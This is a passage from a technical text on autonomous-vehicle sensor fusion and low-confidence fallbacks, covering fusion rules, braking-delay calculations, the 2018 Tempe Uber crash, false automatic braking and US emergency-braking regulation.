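When the camera's score drops from 0.05 to 0.001, the noisy-or output barely changes, whereas the log-odds output falls sharply. However, noisy-or gives too low a score when the paths agree, combining two scores of 0.90 into 0.84. Its output is therefore not a calibrated probability, and a developer who sets a threshold on it has to recalibrate it. The log-odds rule is correct if the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent, but its performance also degrades the most when these conditions don't hold.

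Tian and colleagues also flatten the probabilities of a path that seems to be in trouble. They record how uncertain each path's network is on its training images, with an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. For a new image with average uncertainty $u$, they multiply the logits by

$$\delta = \frac{\mu}{\max(0,\; u - \mu - \sigma) + \mu}$$

If $\mu$ is 0.20, $\sigma$ is 0.05 and $u$ is 0.65, then $\delta$ is one third. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 then give a top probability of 0.61 instead of 0.94. The method works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image.

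They tested it in a driving simulator on colour and depth images, using networks that label every pixel. They trained the networks on clear scenes and moderate fog, then added damage the networks had not seen. The figures below are intersection over union for the labelled areas, averaged over classes, in per cent.

| Fusion method | Clear scene | Colour image blacked out | Noise in depth image | Average of 12 conditions |
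|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMA, a network that learns to fuse | 87.4 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 |
| Product of probabilities | 84.3 | 61.8 | 50.5 | 68.3 |
| Noisy-or | 82.6 | 70.8 | 63.7 | 71.8 |
| Noisy-or with ordinary temperature scaling | 82.6 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| UNO: noisy-or with $\delta$ | 82.6 | 79.7 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| UNO with SSMA as an extra path | 86.7 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

The product of probabilities is the log-odds rule with equal priors. It performed better than noisy-or in clear scenes but worse once a sensor failed, as the worked case would suggest. Ordinary temperature scaling made no difference on average, because a single constant fitted in known conditions can't adjust to a blackout. Of these methods, the learned network performed best in clear scenes and worst when the colour image went dark.

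No single measure of uncertainty detected every kind of damage. When Tian and colleagues added impulse noise (random black and white pixels) to the colour image, a measure based on Monte Carlo dropout left $\delta$ at 1.00, meaning no reaction, while a small network trained to predict a temperature reduced it to 0.05. With motion blur, the dropout measure reduced $\delta$ to 0.13 and the predicted temperature left it at 1.00. Tian and colleagues therefore compute several values of $\delta$ and use the lowest. The final version uses the predicted temperature and the entropy of the softmax, which need no repeated passes. Neither fully detected heavy noise in the depth image, and the score there was 64.8.

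### Learning the weights inside the network

Most recent systems fuse the paths earlier, as features inside a network, and learn the weights during training. Bijelic and colleagues guide the fusion with the entropy of the raw sensor data. They divide each sensor's image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and measure how varied the pixel values are in each patch, so a patch washed out by fog has lower entropy than one full of detail. The network uses the resulting entropy map to scale each sensor's features by a factor between 0 and 1.

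This entropy comes from the measurements before any classification, so it is distinct from a classifier's confidence, and an overconfident classifier can't inflate it. But it won't flag a person in an unfamiliar posture in good light, because that image is full of detail. Random noise also raises entropy, so high entropy doesn't always mean useful data.

They trained only on data from clear weather and tested on real fog, snow and rain. The table gives average precision for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels. All the fused versions also use the gated camera.

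| Input or method | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| Fusion just before the boxes | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| Fusion throughout the network | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| The same, guided by entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

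The camera appears to do better in dense fog than in clear weather. Bijelic and colleagues explain that scenes can be simpler in bad weather, for example when fewer cars hide one another, so comparisons are more reliable within a column than along a row. In dense fog, both fusion methods without entropy did worse than the camera alone. They had learned from clear-weather data that the lidar and camera agree, and they kept using the lidar after it had failed. Adding a sensor can therefore make a vehicle less safe if the fusion weights don't adjust when that sensor fails.

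Entropy guidance brought the fused result back above the camera alone, by about 3 points. It added 5 points in clear weather and 4 in dense fog, so the benefit can't come only from detecting the failed lidar. For the cars easiest to detect in dense fog, the entropy-guided system scored 87.7 and the camera alone scored 87.9.

Mohan and colleagues use deliberately corrupted images to train a small network whose output sets the weight of the camera features. They change a camera image's brightness or blank it out, then measure the distance $d$ between the main network's features for the clean and corrupted versions. The small network learns to predict $d$ from the corrupted features alone, so it can estimate $d$ on the road, where no clean copy exists. The system multiplies the camera features by $e^{-d}$ before adding them to the lidar features. The camera features keep about 90% of their strength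 when $d$ is 0.1 and 14% when $d$ is 2.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be this method. The task was to label every lidar point and separate individual objects. When sensors failed, the method's score dropped by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a strong earlier fusion system. The two were comparable in clean conditions. The design protects only against a bad camera, because the lidar features always get full weight. In the fog that Bijelic and colleagues recorded, the lidar would have been the unreliable sensor.

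*RAF* (2026), which fuses camera, lidar and radar, learns such weights by training the camera's reliability map directly. If the only training signal were whether the final boxes are right, the network would get no direct information about which part of an image the weather has spoiled. *SARFusion* (2026) sends each object separately to a camera branch, a lidar branch or a fused branch. It bases this choice on an estimate for the whole scene and evidence about the object, because fog affects everything in view while a parked van hides only one person.

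Venkatachalam and colleagues keep the detectors fixed and learn only a correction to each likelihood ratio. Their network uses the patch of camera image around a possible pedestrian to move a sensor's ratio towards 1 when conditions make that sensor uninformative. On KITTI scenes with artificial fog, average precision stayed at 56% at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres. This was a relative gain of 14% over fusion with fixed weights, which implies about 49% for the fixed version. Simulated fog lets researchers control visibility exactly, but it includes only the effects they thought to model.

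Averaging and noisy-or leave each path's output intact, so engineers can test it and see which path caused a mistake. Weights inside a network give better results in familiar conditions, but the network may not produce separate camera and lidar outputs to compare. A vehicle that needs to detect disagreement between paths should keep at least one path outside the fusion.

### Switching to another path altogether

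Chakraborty and colleagues tested a complete switch in a flight simulator. A small aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second while a network estimated its distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images. In one morning scene, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft stayed on the runway.

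A failure detector, rather than the network's confidence, served as the trigger. It was trained on 240,000 camera images, each labelled by whether the aircraft was computed to end up leaving the runway from that position. This outcome matters more than the size of the error in the position estimate. A large error often did no harm because later steering corrected it, while a small one sometimes grew until the aircraft left the runway.

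The detector's threshold was set using conformal prediction to catch 99.5% of failures. In evening light, which was absent from training, the detector caught an average of 99.2% across five runways. On one of the two runways that were also absent from training, it caught 99.9% of failures but classified only about 71% of images correctly, so nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms. These false alarms are tolerable if the fallback only swaps one good position estimate for another.

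When the detector raised an alarm, the controller took the aircraft's position from a simulated GPS receiver instead of the camera. Far fewer starting positions then led the aircraft off the runway, although Chakraborty and colleagues show this only in a plot. The 42% reduction in failures they report came from a different fallback, which slows the aircraft.

The GPS path was reliable because the simulator produced it by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, to the true position. It therefore had no outages and shared no errors with the camera. An error of 1 metre is harmless on a runway with 10 metres on either side, but a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres on either side. GPS also cannot detect pedestrians, so this kind of switch can replace a car's estimate of its own position but not its detection of other people.

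In the safety envelope, the software switches to a path that engineers have verified within certain limits, but the conditions that trigger the switch may lie outside those limits. If heavy snow lowers the camera's confidence, for example, a lidar path verified in dry weather is a poor fallback, and the software should check the lidar's condition before it switches.

### Asking the same sensor again

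A vehicle can also wait for another frame, as Boursinos and Koutsoukos's traffic-sign system did. Its errors were most common at the start of each approach, when the sign was far away and looked small. The new frames helped because the car had moved closer, so the classifier received a larger image of the sign.

If nothing changes between frames, combining their scores again double-counts the evidence. Five frames at 0.9, treated as independent, fuse to 0.99998, but if the same shadow caused all five scores, the right value is still 0.9. A repeat query helps most when the measurement changes, for example in distance, exposure time or angle. Bijelic and colleagues suggest adjusting the lidar's power or noise settings to the conditions, but they leave this to future work.

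### When confident paths disagree

Two perception paths that disagree sharply can produce the same fused score as two that agree. Lidar at 0.90 and camera at 0.05 give 0.32, and so do lidar at 0.40 and camera at 0.41. In the first case, one path is badly wrong, and a slightly different calibration would have reversed the result. In the second, both scores are slightly below 0.5, and another frame may resolve the uncertainty. The gap between the two log-odds is 5.1 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so the software should report it along with the fused score to distinguish such cases.

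Many systems settle conflicts by always favouring one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they often discard radar measurements that are inconsistent with the camera. In its experiments, attacks on the camera badly degraded detection, whereas attacks on the radar had comparatively little effect. Radar is hard to exploit when the software ignores it, but it also can't correct the camera. The paper recommends being equally sceptical of both sensors and comparing their measurements of the space around the car. It also warns that fusion with fixed behaviour can't respond to a sensor that deteriorates gradually until perception fails severely.

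Driving conditions often indicate which path is less reliable. If the lidar reports a person on an unlit road and the camera shows nothing, the software should accept the lidar report, because the camera's failure to detect anyone in the dark is weak evidence that the road is empty. In daylight with a clean lens, a camera image of an empty road is stronger evidence. Seshan recounts that Boss, a robot car from Carnegie Mellon University, treated a dust cloud it had kicked up as an obstacle. With a clear camera view, the software might have rejected that detection. When the conditions don't show which path is more reliable, the software can't choose between them from their confidences alone. It has to use a third path or act as though the more dangerous report is true.

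### Letting any path trigger caution

The most cautious rule slows the car whenever any path reports a pedestrian. In the worked case it gives 0.90 whatever the camera's score, so an overconfident camera can't cancel the lidar's warning. But the paths' false alarms add up. Suppose a vehicle has three independent paths, each of which misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty frames.

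| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms per empty frame | False alarms per hour at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one path | 0.0125% | 2.97% | 1,069 |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | 11 |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.0001% | 0.04 |

Requiring detections from two of the three paths, rather than any one, removes 99% of the false alarms but misses 58 times as many pedestrians. Both figures depend heavily on the paths making errors independently. If a common cause hides 1% of pedestrians from all three paths, and each path still misses 5% in total, the any-path rule misses about 1.0% and the two-of-three rule about 1.5%. The two-of-three rule then misses only about 1.5 times as many pedestrians, while the any-path rule still produces a hundred times as many false alarms unless those share causes too.

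Developers can reduce the any-path rule's false alarms by requiring a higher score from each path. To match the two-of-three rule's 11 false alarms an hour, each path would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, and would then miss more pedestrians. If the paths' errors are independent, the any-path rule still misses fewer pedestrians than the two-of-three rule as long as each path misses no more than about 19%. With the common cause included, the limit falls to about 17%. Whether a real detector can cut its false alarms a hundredfold while staying under the limit depends on how well its scores separate pedestrians from everything else. Developers can measure this on recorded drives before choosing a rule.

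## Braking, slowing and stopping when confidence is low

Even if a vehicle combines its perception paths well, the fused probability for some objects will not be close to 0 or 1. If no other path can resolve the uncertainty in time, the car has to ease off, brake gently, brake hard or stop. Each of these responses has drawbacks if the road turns out to be clear, and the drawbacks get worse the harder the car brakes.

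### Two triggers for the same brakes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), now standard on almost all new cars in the United States, brakes when the software has very high confidence that the car is about to hit something. A confidence fallback triggers when the software's confidence is too low to establish what is ahead or whether the way is clear. Raising the AEB threshold therefore makes the car brake less often, while raising the confidence threshold makes it fall back more often.

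Suppose AEB brakes when the probability of a person in the car's path is above 0.9, and the confidence fallback slows the car when the classifier's confidence in its most likely answer is below 0.9. If the probability of a person is 0.97, AEB brakes. If it is 0.02, neither triggers, because the classifier assigns a 98% probability to the path being clear. If it is 0.5, only the fallback triggers. With AEB alone, the car would continue at full speed towards an object that has a 50% chance of being a person.

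The two triggers also call for different amounts of braking. By the time a collision is nearly certain, little distance is left and only full braking helps. Doubt about the scene often arises while the object is still far away, and slowing slightly may be enough until the sensors have a better view.

### What a second of waiting costs

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², which a good dry road allows, it stops in about 12 metres. If an obstacle is 20 metres ahead and the brakes act at once, the car stops with 8 metres to spare. If the software first waits one second for confirmation, only 6.1 metres remain when braking starts. The impact speed is

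$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - v\tau)}$$

where $v$ is the initial speed, $a$ the deceleration, $d$ the distance to the obstacle and $\tau$ the wait. This gives 9.8 m/s, or 35 km/h.

| Wait before full braking | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops 7.9 m short |
| 0.25 s | Stops 4.5 m short |
| 0.5 s | Stops 1.0 m short |
| 0.6 s | Hits at 9 km/h |
| 0.75 s | Hits at 23 km/h |
| 1 s | Hits at 35 km/h |
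| 1.25 s | Hits at 44 km/h |

The vehicle can wait up to 0.57 seconds before braking and still avoid a collision, but beyond that the impact speed rises steeply. Braking reduces $v^2$ by the same amount in every metre, so the vehicle loses the most speed in the last metres before it stops, and a slightly longer delay means it hits the obstacle before covering those metres.

### Combining confidence, time to collision and the cost of a false stop

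These figures can be built into a decision rule. Let $q$ be the calibrated probability that the obstacle is real and in the car's path, and $C_s$ the cost of a needless stop. If the obstacle is real, the harm is $H_0$ when the car brakes at once and $H_\tau$ when it waits $\tau$ seconds before braking. If the obstacle is not real, the wait reveals this with probability $r$ and the car avoids the stop. The expected costs are then

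$$\text{brake now: } qH_0 + (1-q)\,C_s \qquad \text{wait: } qH_\tau + (1-q)(1-r)\,C_s$$

and braking at once is better when

$$q\,(H_\tau - H_0) > (1-q)\,r\,C_s.$$

The time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, affects the decision through $H_\tau$. In the example, the time to collision starts at 1.44 seconds, and full braking can prevent the impact until it falls to 0.87 seconds. Before then, a short wait adds no harm, so the left side is zero and the car should wait for another frame. After that, every frame of waiting adds harm.

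Suppose the harm from a collision grows with the square of the impact speed and is 1,000 at 50 km/h, while the harm from a needless stop is 1. If a car travelling at 50 km/h has reached the last point at which it can stop before an obstacle, waiting one more 0.1-second frame before braking would mean an impact at 17 km/h, with a harm of 115. If that frame has a 50% chance of exposing a false alarm, the car should brake as soon as $q$, the probability that the obstacle is real, exceeds 0.4%. If a lorry close behind raises the harm from a needless stop to 20, the threshold rises to 8%. Both thresholds are far below the 90% that would count as high confidence.

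With a limit of 0.4%, a car that passes 200 people an hour at the kerb, each with a 0.5% chance of being about to enter its path, would brake hard for all of them, and on average one of those stops would be necessary. The assigned penalties justify this, but few passengers would tolerate it.

Gentle braking during the wait avoids much of the dilemma. If the car in the example decelerates at 3 m/s² while it waits one second for confirmation, then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 20 centimetres short of the obstacle instead of hitting it at 35 km/h. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed by 11 km/h and can speed up again. The calculation leaves out the short delay before the brakes take effect, so a real car would need to start braking slightly earlier.

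Gentle braking also protects the traffic behind. Suppose a driver follows one second behind at 50 km/h and needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the car ahead suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at about 38 km/h even when braking just as hard. If the car ahead starts by braking at 3 m/s², the follower has time to react and stays more than 8 metres away.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

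| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
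| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at about 71 km/h. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Every time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from what objects with the new label usually do. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane usually travels along that lane, and the software treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. She was crossing the road the whole time, and comparing her positions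 one second apart would have shown this.

At 1.2 seconds the software placed her in the car's path, and a second design decision took effect. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this period began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

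After the second had passed, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, which may not have begun before the operator grabbed the wheel. The car had slowed somewhat for a planned right turn and hit the woman at 63 km/h. The system never applied emergency braking, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

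A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second wait would have made little difference unless Uber had also let the brakes act faster. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had started braking then, but kept to Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ on how fast deceleration could build up, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h. At that rate, reaching the permitted 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, which is longer than the time left. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no wait, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

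The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

### Which failures a confidence trigger could have addressed

The changing labels were a usable warning. From 3.8 seconds before impact, the label alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other", while an object remained in view ahead. At the start of this period, the car was about 72 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 3 m/s², well below Uber's definition of an emergency, would have stopped it in about 67 metres. A fallback that slowed the car when the labels were unstable could have prevented the crash without identifying the object.

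It is less clear whether a threshold on the classifier's confidence would have done the same, because the timeline lists labels without probabilities. If the classifier gave "vehicle" 0.55 and "other" 0.45 and then the reverse, a threshold of 0.8 would have triggered the fallback repeatedly. But it could also have switched from one label at 0.95 to another at 0.95. Every frame would then have passed the threshold, and only a check across frames would have detected the contradiction.

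High confidence in the class would not have corrected the path prediction either. At 2.5 seconds the system labelled her a bicycle and predicted travel along the left lane. The classifier could reasonably have been confident in that label, since she was pushing a bicycle, but the predicted path was wrong. The software did not give pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from the observed motion of an object that it had continuously labelled as a pedestrian.

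A low confidence score would not have helped either if its alarm had gone to the same emergency logic, because a fallback trigger that fires in time is useless if the next component suppresses braking. Uber suppressed braking because of false alarms, which confidence triggers also raise. A mild first response would have made false alarms more tolerable and the suppression less necessary.

The Volvo had an independent safeguard for the last two seconds before impact, a factory-fitted AEB system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system disabled it during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations, partly because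 the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are a best case, but a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom supports the results. The same model of car, travelling at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

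The factory system activates when confidence in a collision is high. In Tempe, it would have been more certain protection than a fallback triggered by low confidence, but it would have acted later and with less room for error.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with the Volvo system active. Its own software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, and braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. Uber removed the suppression period gradually and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 72 km/h. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original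 impact, but this is to be expected because the engineers already knew the details of the crash.

### Slowing in proportion to uncertainty

A car can also adjust its speed continuously instead of waiting for a trigger. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a driverless racing car that follows a track marked by coloured cones. A classifier uses the camera image to predict which of seven classes the track ahead belongs to: straight, three sharpnesses of left turn, or three of right turn.

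The classifier is a random-set neural network, which can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "medium or hard left", as well as to a single class. It classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. The team also collected 268 images of fallen cones, randomly placed cones and confusing turns, and left them out of training. The random-set network's entropy was clearly higher on these images than on regular ones, and it separated the two groups better than the other two networks' entropy did.

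The car multiplies the planner's requested speed by a factor that depends on this entropy. The last column below shows a calculated equivalent for each entropy range, using the simple case in which the network divides its probability equally among some of the seven classes.

| Entropy | Share of requested speed | Equal split that gives this entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% | Up to four classes |
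| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% | – |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% | Five classes |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% | Six classes |
| 2.6 or more | Stop | All seven classes |

The equal splits are based on entropy in bits. Manchingal and colleagues label one value of about 2.5 as nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, but entropy over seven classes cannot exceed 1.95 nats. If entropy were measured in nats, the car would never slow down.

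These settings allow high speeds even when the classifier is uncertain. A classifier that gives 0.5 to "straight" and 0.5 to "hard left" has an entropy of 1, so the car keeps its full speed towards what may be a sharp bend. Entropy doesn't depend on which classes are involved. When the classifier mistook a hard right turn for an easy left in the test images, the average entropy was 2.31, at which the car would still drive at 80% of the requested speed. A safer rule would use the probabilities directly and set a speed at which the car could handle every reasonably likely layout.

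On a regular track, the car stayed close to the requested speed for about the first 35 seconds, then slowed at bends where the entropy peaked. On a track with fallen and random cones, it slowed for long stretches and often nearly stopped. The results compare requested speeds with adjusted ones, so they show that the mechanism works in a moving vehicle, but not that it kept the car on the track more often.

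Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing down shortens it more than proportionally. At 80% of its original speed, a car needs 64% of the original braking distance, and at 60% it needs 36%.

On a road, developers can base the speed on how far ahead the software is confident that the way is clear. If that distance is $d$, the delay before the brakes bite is $t_r$ and the deceleration is $a$, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

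$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t_r^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t_r\right).$$

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and the 5 m/s² assumed earlier for a wet road, this gives a speed of 80 km/h for a clear distance of 60 metres, 54 km/h for 30 metres and 43 km/h for 20 metres. The rule needs no cost estimates and no abrupt switch between normal driving and fallback. But it requires a reliable score for empty road, which ordinary detectors don't provide. It also covers only stationary obstacles, so it doesn't account for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van and suddenly shortens the clear distance.

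### Checking the plan instead of the score

A fallback can also be triggered by testing the planned trajectory against fixed rules, without using confidence. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) combines a neural planner, trained on 300 hours of human driving, with a rule-based fallback layer. The layer checks whether the car can physically follow the trajectory, whether it breaks traffic rules, for example by running a red light, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If the trajectory fails any check, the layer generates alternatives that keep the current speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. Of the alternatives that pass all the checks, it uses the one closest to the original plan.

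The researchers compared the planner with and without this layer in simulations based on recorded drives in Palo Alto and San Francisco.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

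SafetyNet's layer added about 73 passive events for every 100 collisions it prevented, which is a good trade-off. A passive event means that the simulated car was more than 5 m/s slower than the car in the recording and had fallen behind it. The layer also reduced uncomfortable braking in this test. In *Centaur*, by contrast, the car made almost no progress when a confidence trigger switched it to stock trajectories. SafetyNet's layer rejects a plan only for a specific reason, and it changes the plan as little as possible.

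Without the fallback layer, however, the planner had a collision every 11 miles, which left a lot of room for improvement. Even with the layer, the simulated car had a collision about every 217 miles, counting any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the road boundary as a collision. Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rate, 150 miles would produce fewer than one collision on average, so the road test is too short to confirm that rate.

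The checks don't use the planner's confidence, so they catch unsafe trajectories equally well whether the planner is confident or uncertain. However, they rely on the perception system's description of the scene. If that system misses a pedestrian, a trajectory through her position can pass every check. Vitelli and colleagues acknowledge that the layer did not fully allow for uncertainty about other road users' movements. In one simulated failure, the car was driving close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory left too little room between them.

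Confidence could fill part of this gap. If the software has low confidence in its prediction of where a cyclist will be in two seconds, the layer can enlarge the area that the trajectory has to avoid. The car then leaves more room or slows down, but only if the object is near its path.

### Needless braking on the road

Truck drivers have already experienced false stops. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation in May 2023 into false automatic braking on certain Freightliner trucks, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. The regulator had received 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, and in some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane. The investigation was still active in late November 2026. In comments on a proposed mandate for heavy trucks, drivers also described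 braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve.

Eighteen complaints are weak evidence of how often false braking occurs, because drivers may not report every event and calculating a rate requires the number of trucks and miles driven. The descriptions are still useful for choosing tests. A shadow and a guardrail are real features that the software misinterprets, so filtering over several frames may not remove these false alarms.

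An unexpected stop is dangerous even for a car. Between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. These figures don't establish that needless braking was the cause, but rear-end collisions are the obvious risk of braking needlessly more often.

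### What regulators demand

The US standard for emergency braking on light vehicles is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian.

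The standard includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover road trenches, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to any braking by the driver. These tests are sensible because metal plates and parked cars reflect radar strongly. But a system can pass both and still brake for shadows and guardrails, and two scenes are too few to support any claim about false stops per hour of driving.

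UN Regulation 152, already in force for cars and vans in Europe and many other countries, requires manufacturers to design emergency braking systems that avoid braking when no collision is imminent.

Both rules deal with braking for an expected collision. A manufacturer can comply with either even if its cars don't slow down when the classifier is unsure. The rules influence confidence thresholds indirectly, because a car that has to stop for a pedestrian in the dark needs a lower threshold for braking than one that is allowed to ignore her.

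Major manufacturers must comply with the US standard FMVSS 127 by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which AEB systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although some headlines reported the extension as final.

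FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* adds that smaller manufacturers would have until September 2032 to comply. The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and set out how to verify that a system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. Malfunction detection is relevant to fallbacks because a camera that can no longer capture a clear image should trigger a warning whatever its classifier's confidence.

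The car industry objects to the standard itself as well as the date. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, sued in early 2025 and called the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story on Boursorama, reports that the case is still pending. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars unpredictable and erratic to drive.

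This complaint reflects a real trade-off. At 100 km/h with a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs 48 metres to stop, four times as far as at 50 km/h, so the system must commit to braking while the vehicle ahead is farther away and the evidence is weaker. With the same sensors and software, earlier braking means more false stops. The size of the increase has to be measured, and the Alliance has an interest in a high estimate. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, and it is now inviting comments on technical changes.

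### When the stopping manoeuvre causes the harm

The rules on false braking cover unnecessary stops, but a necessary stop can also go wrong if the vehicle misinterprets what has happened.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. In its recall notice the following month, Cruise stated that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to get out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would remain stationary in similar cases.

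Pulling over is a standard minimal risk manoeuvre, and it would have been reasonable if the car had only had a dented door. Here it added to her injuries because it relied on a wrong description of the scene. Engineers often treat the fallback as safe and concentrate on when to trigger it, but pulling over involves driving, which requires accurate information about what is around and beneath the car.

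Suppose that, in such cases, the cost rule assigns 1,000 to dragging a person and 1 to standing still in the lane, which blocks traffic and risks a rear-end collision. Moving is then better only if the probability that someone is under or against the car is below 0.1%. Immediately after an impact with an object that the software has not accounted for, the available data can hardly justify an estimate that low. The software should keep the car stationary until a person, or a sensor with a view of the area around the wheels, has confirmed that the car is clear.

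Standing still can also be dangerous. On a level crossing, or in the fast lane of a motorway at night, staying put might carry a penalty of 500 instead of 1, and moving would then be better even at a 40% probability of harming someone. The software therefore needs to estimate the danger of staying as well as the danger of moving. A low classifier confidence score does not measure either danger, so it can be a reason to start a fallback but is not enough to choose the manoeuvre.

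## Handing control to a driver or a remote operator

A vehicle that can't resolve an uncertain scene can pass the decision to a driver or a remote operator. That person may recognise what the classifier can't, but needs seconds to respond, and some people take much longer than others.

### A takeover, second by second

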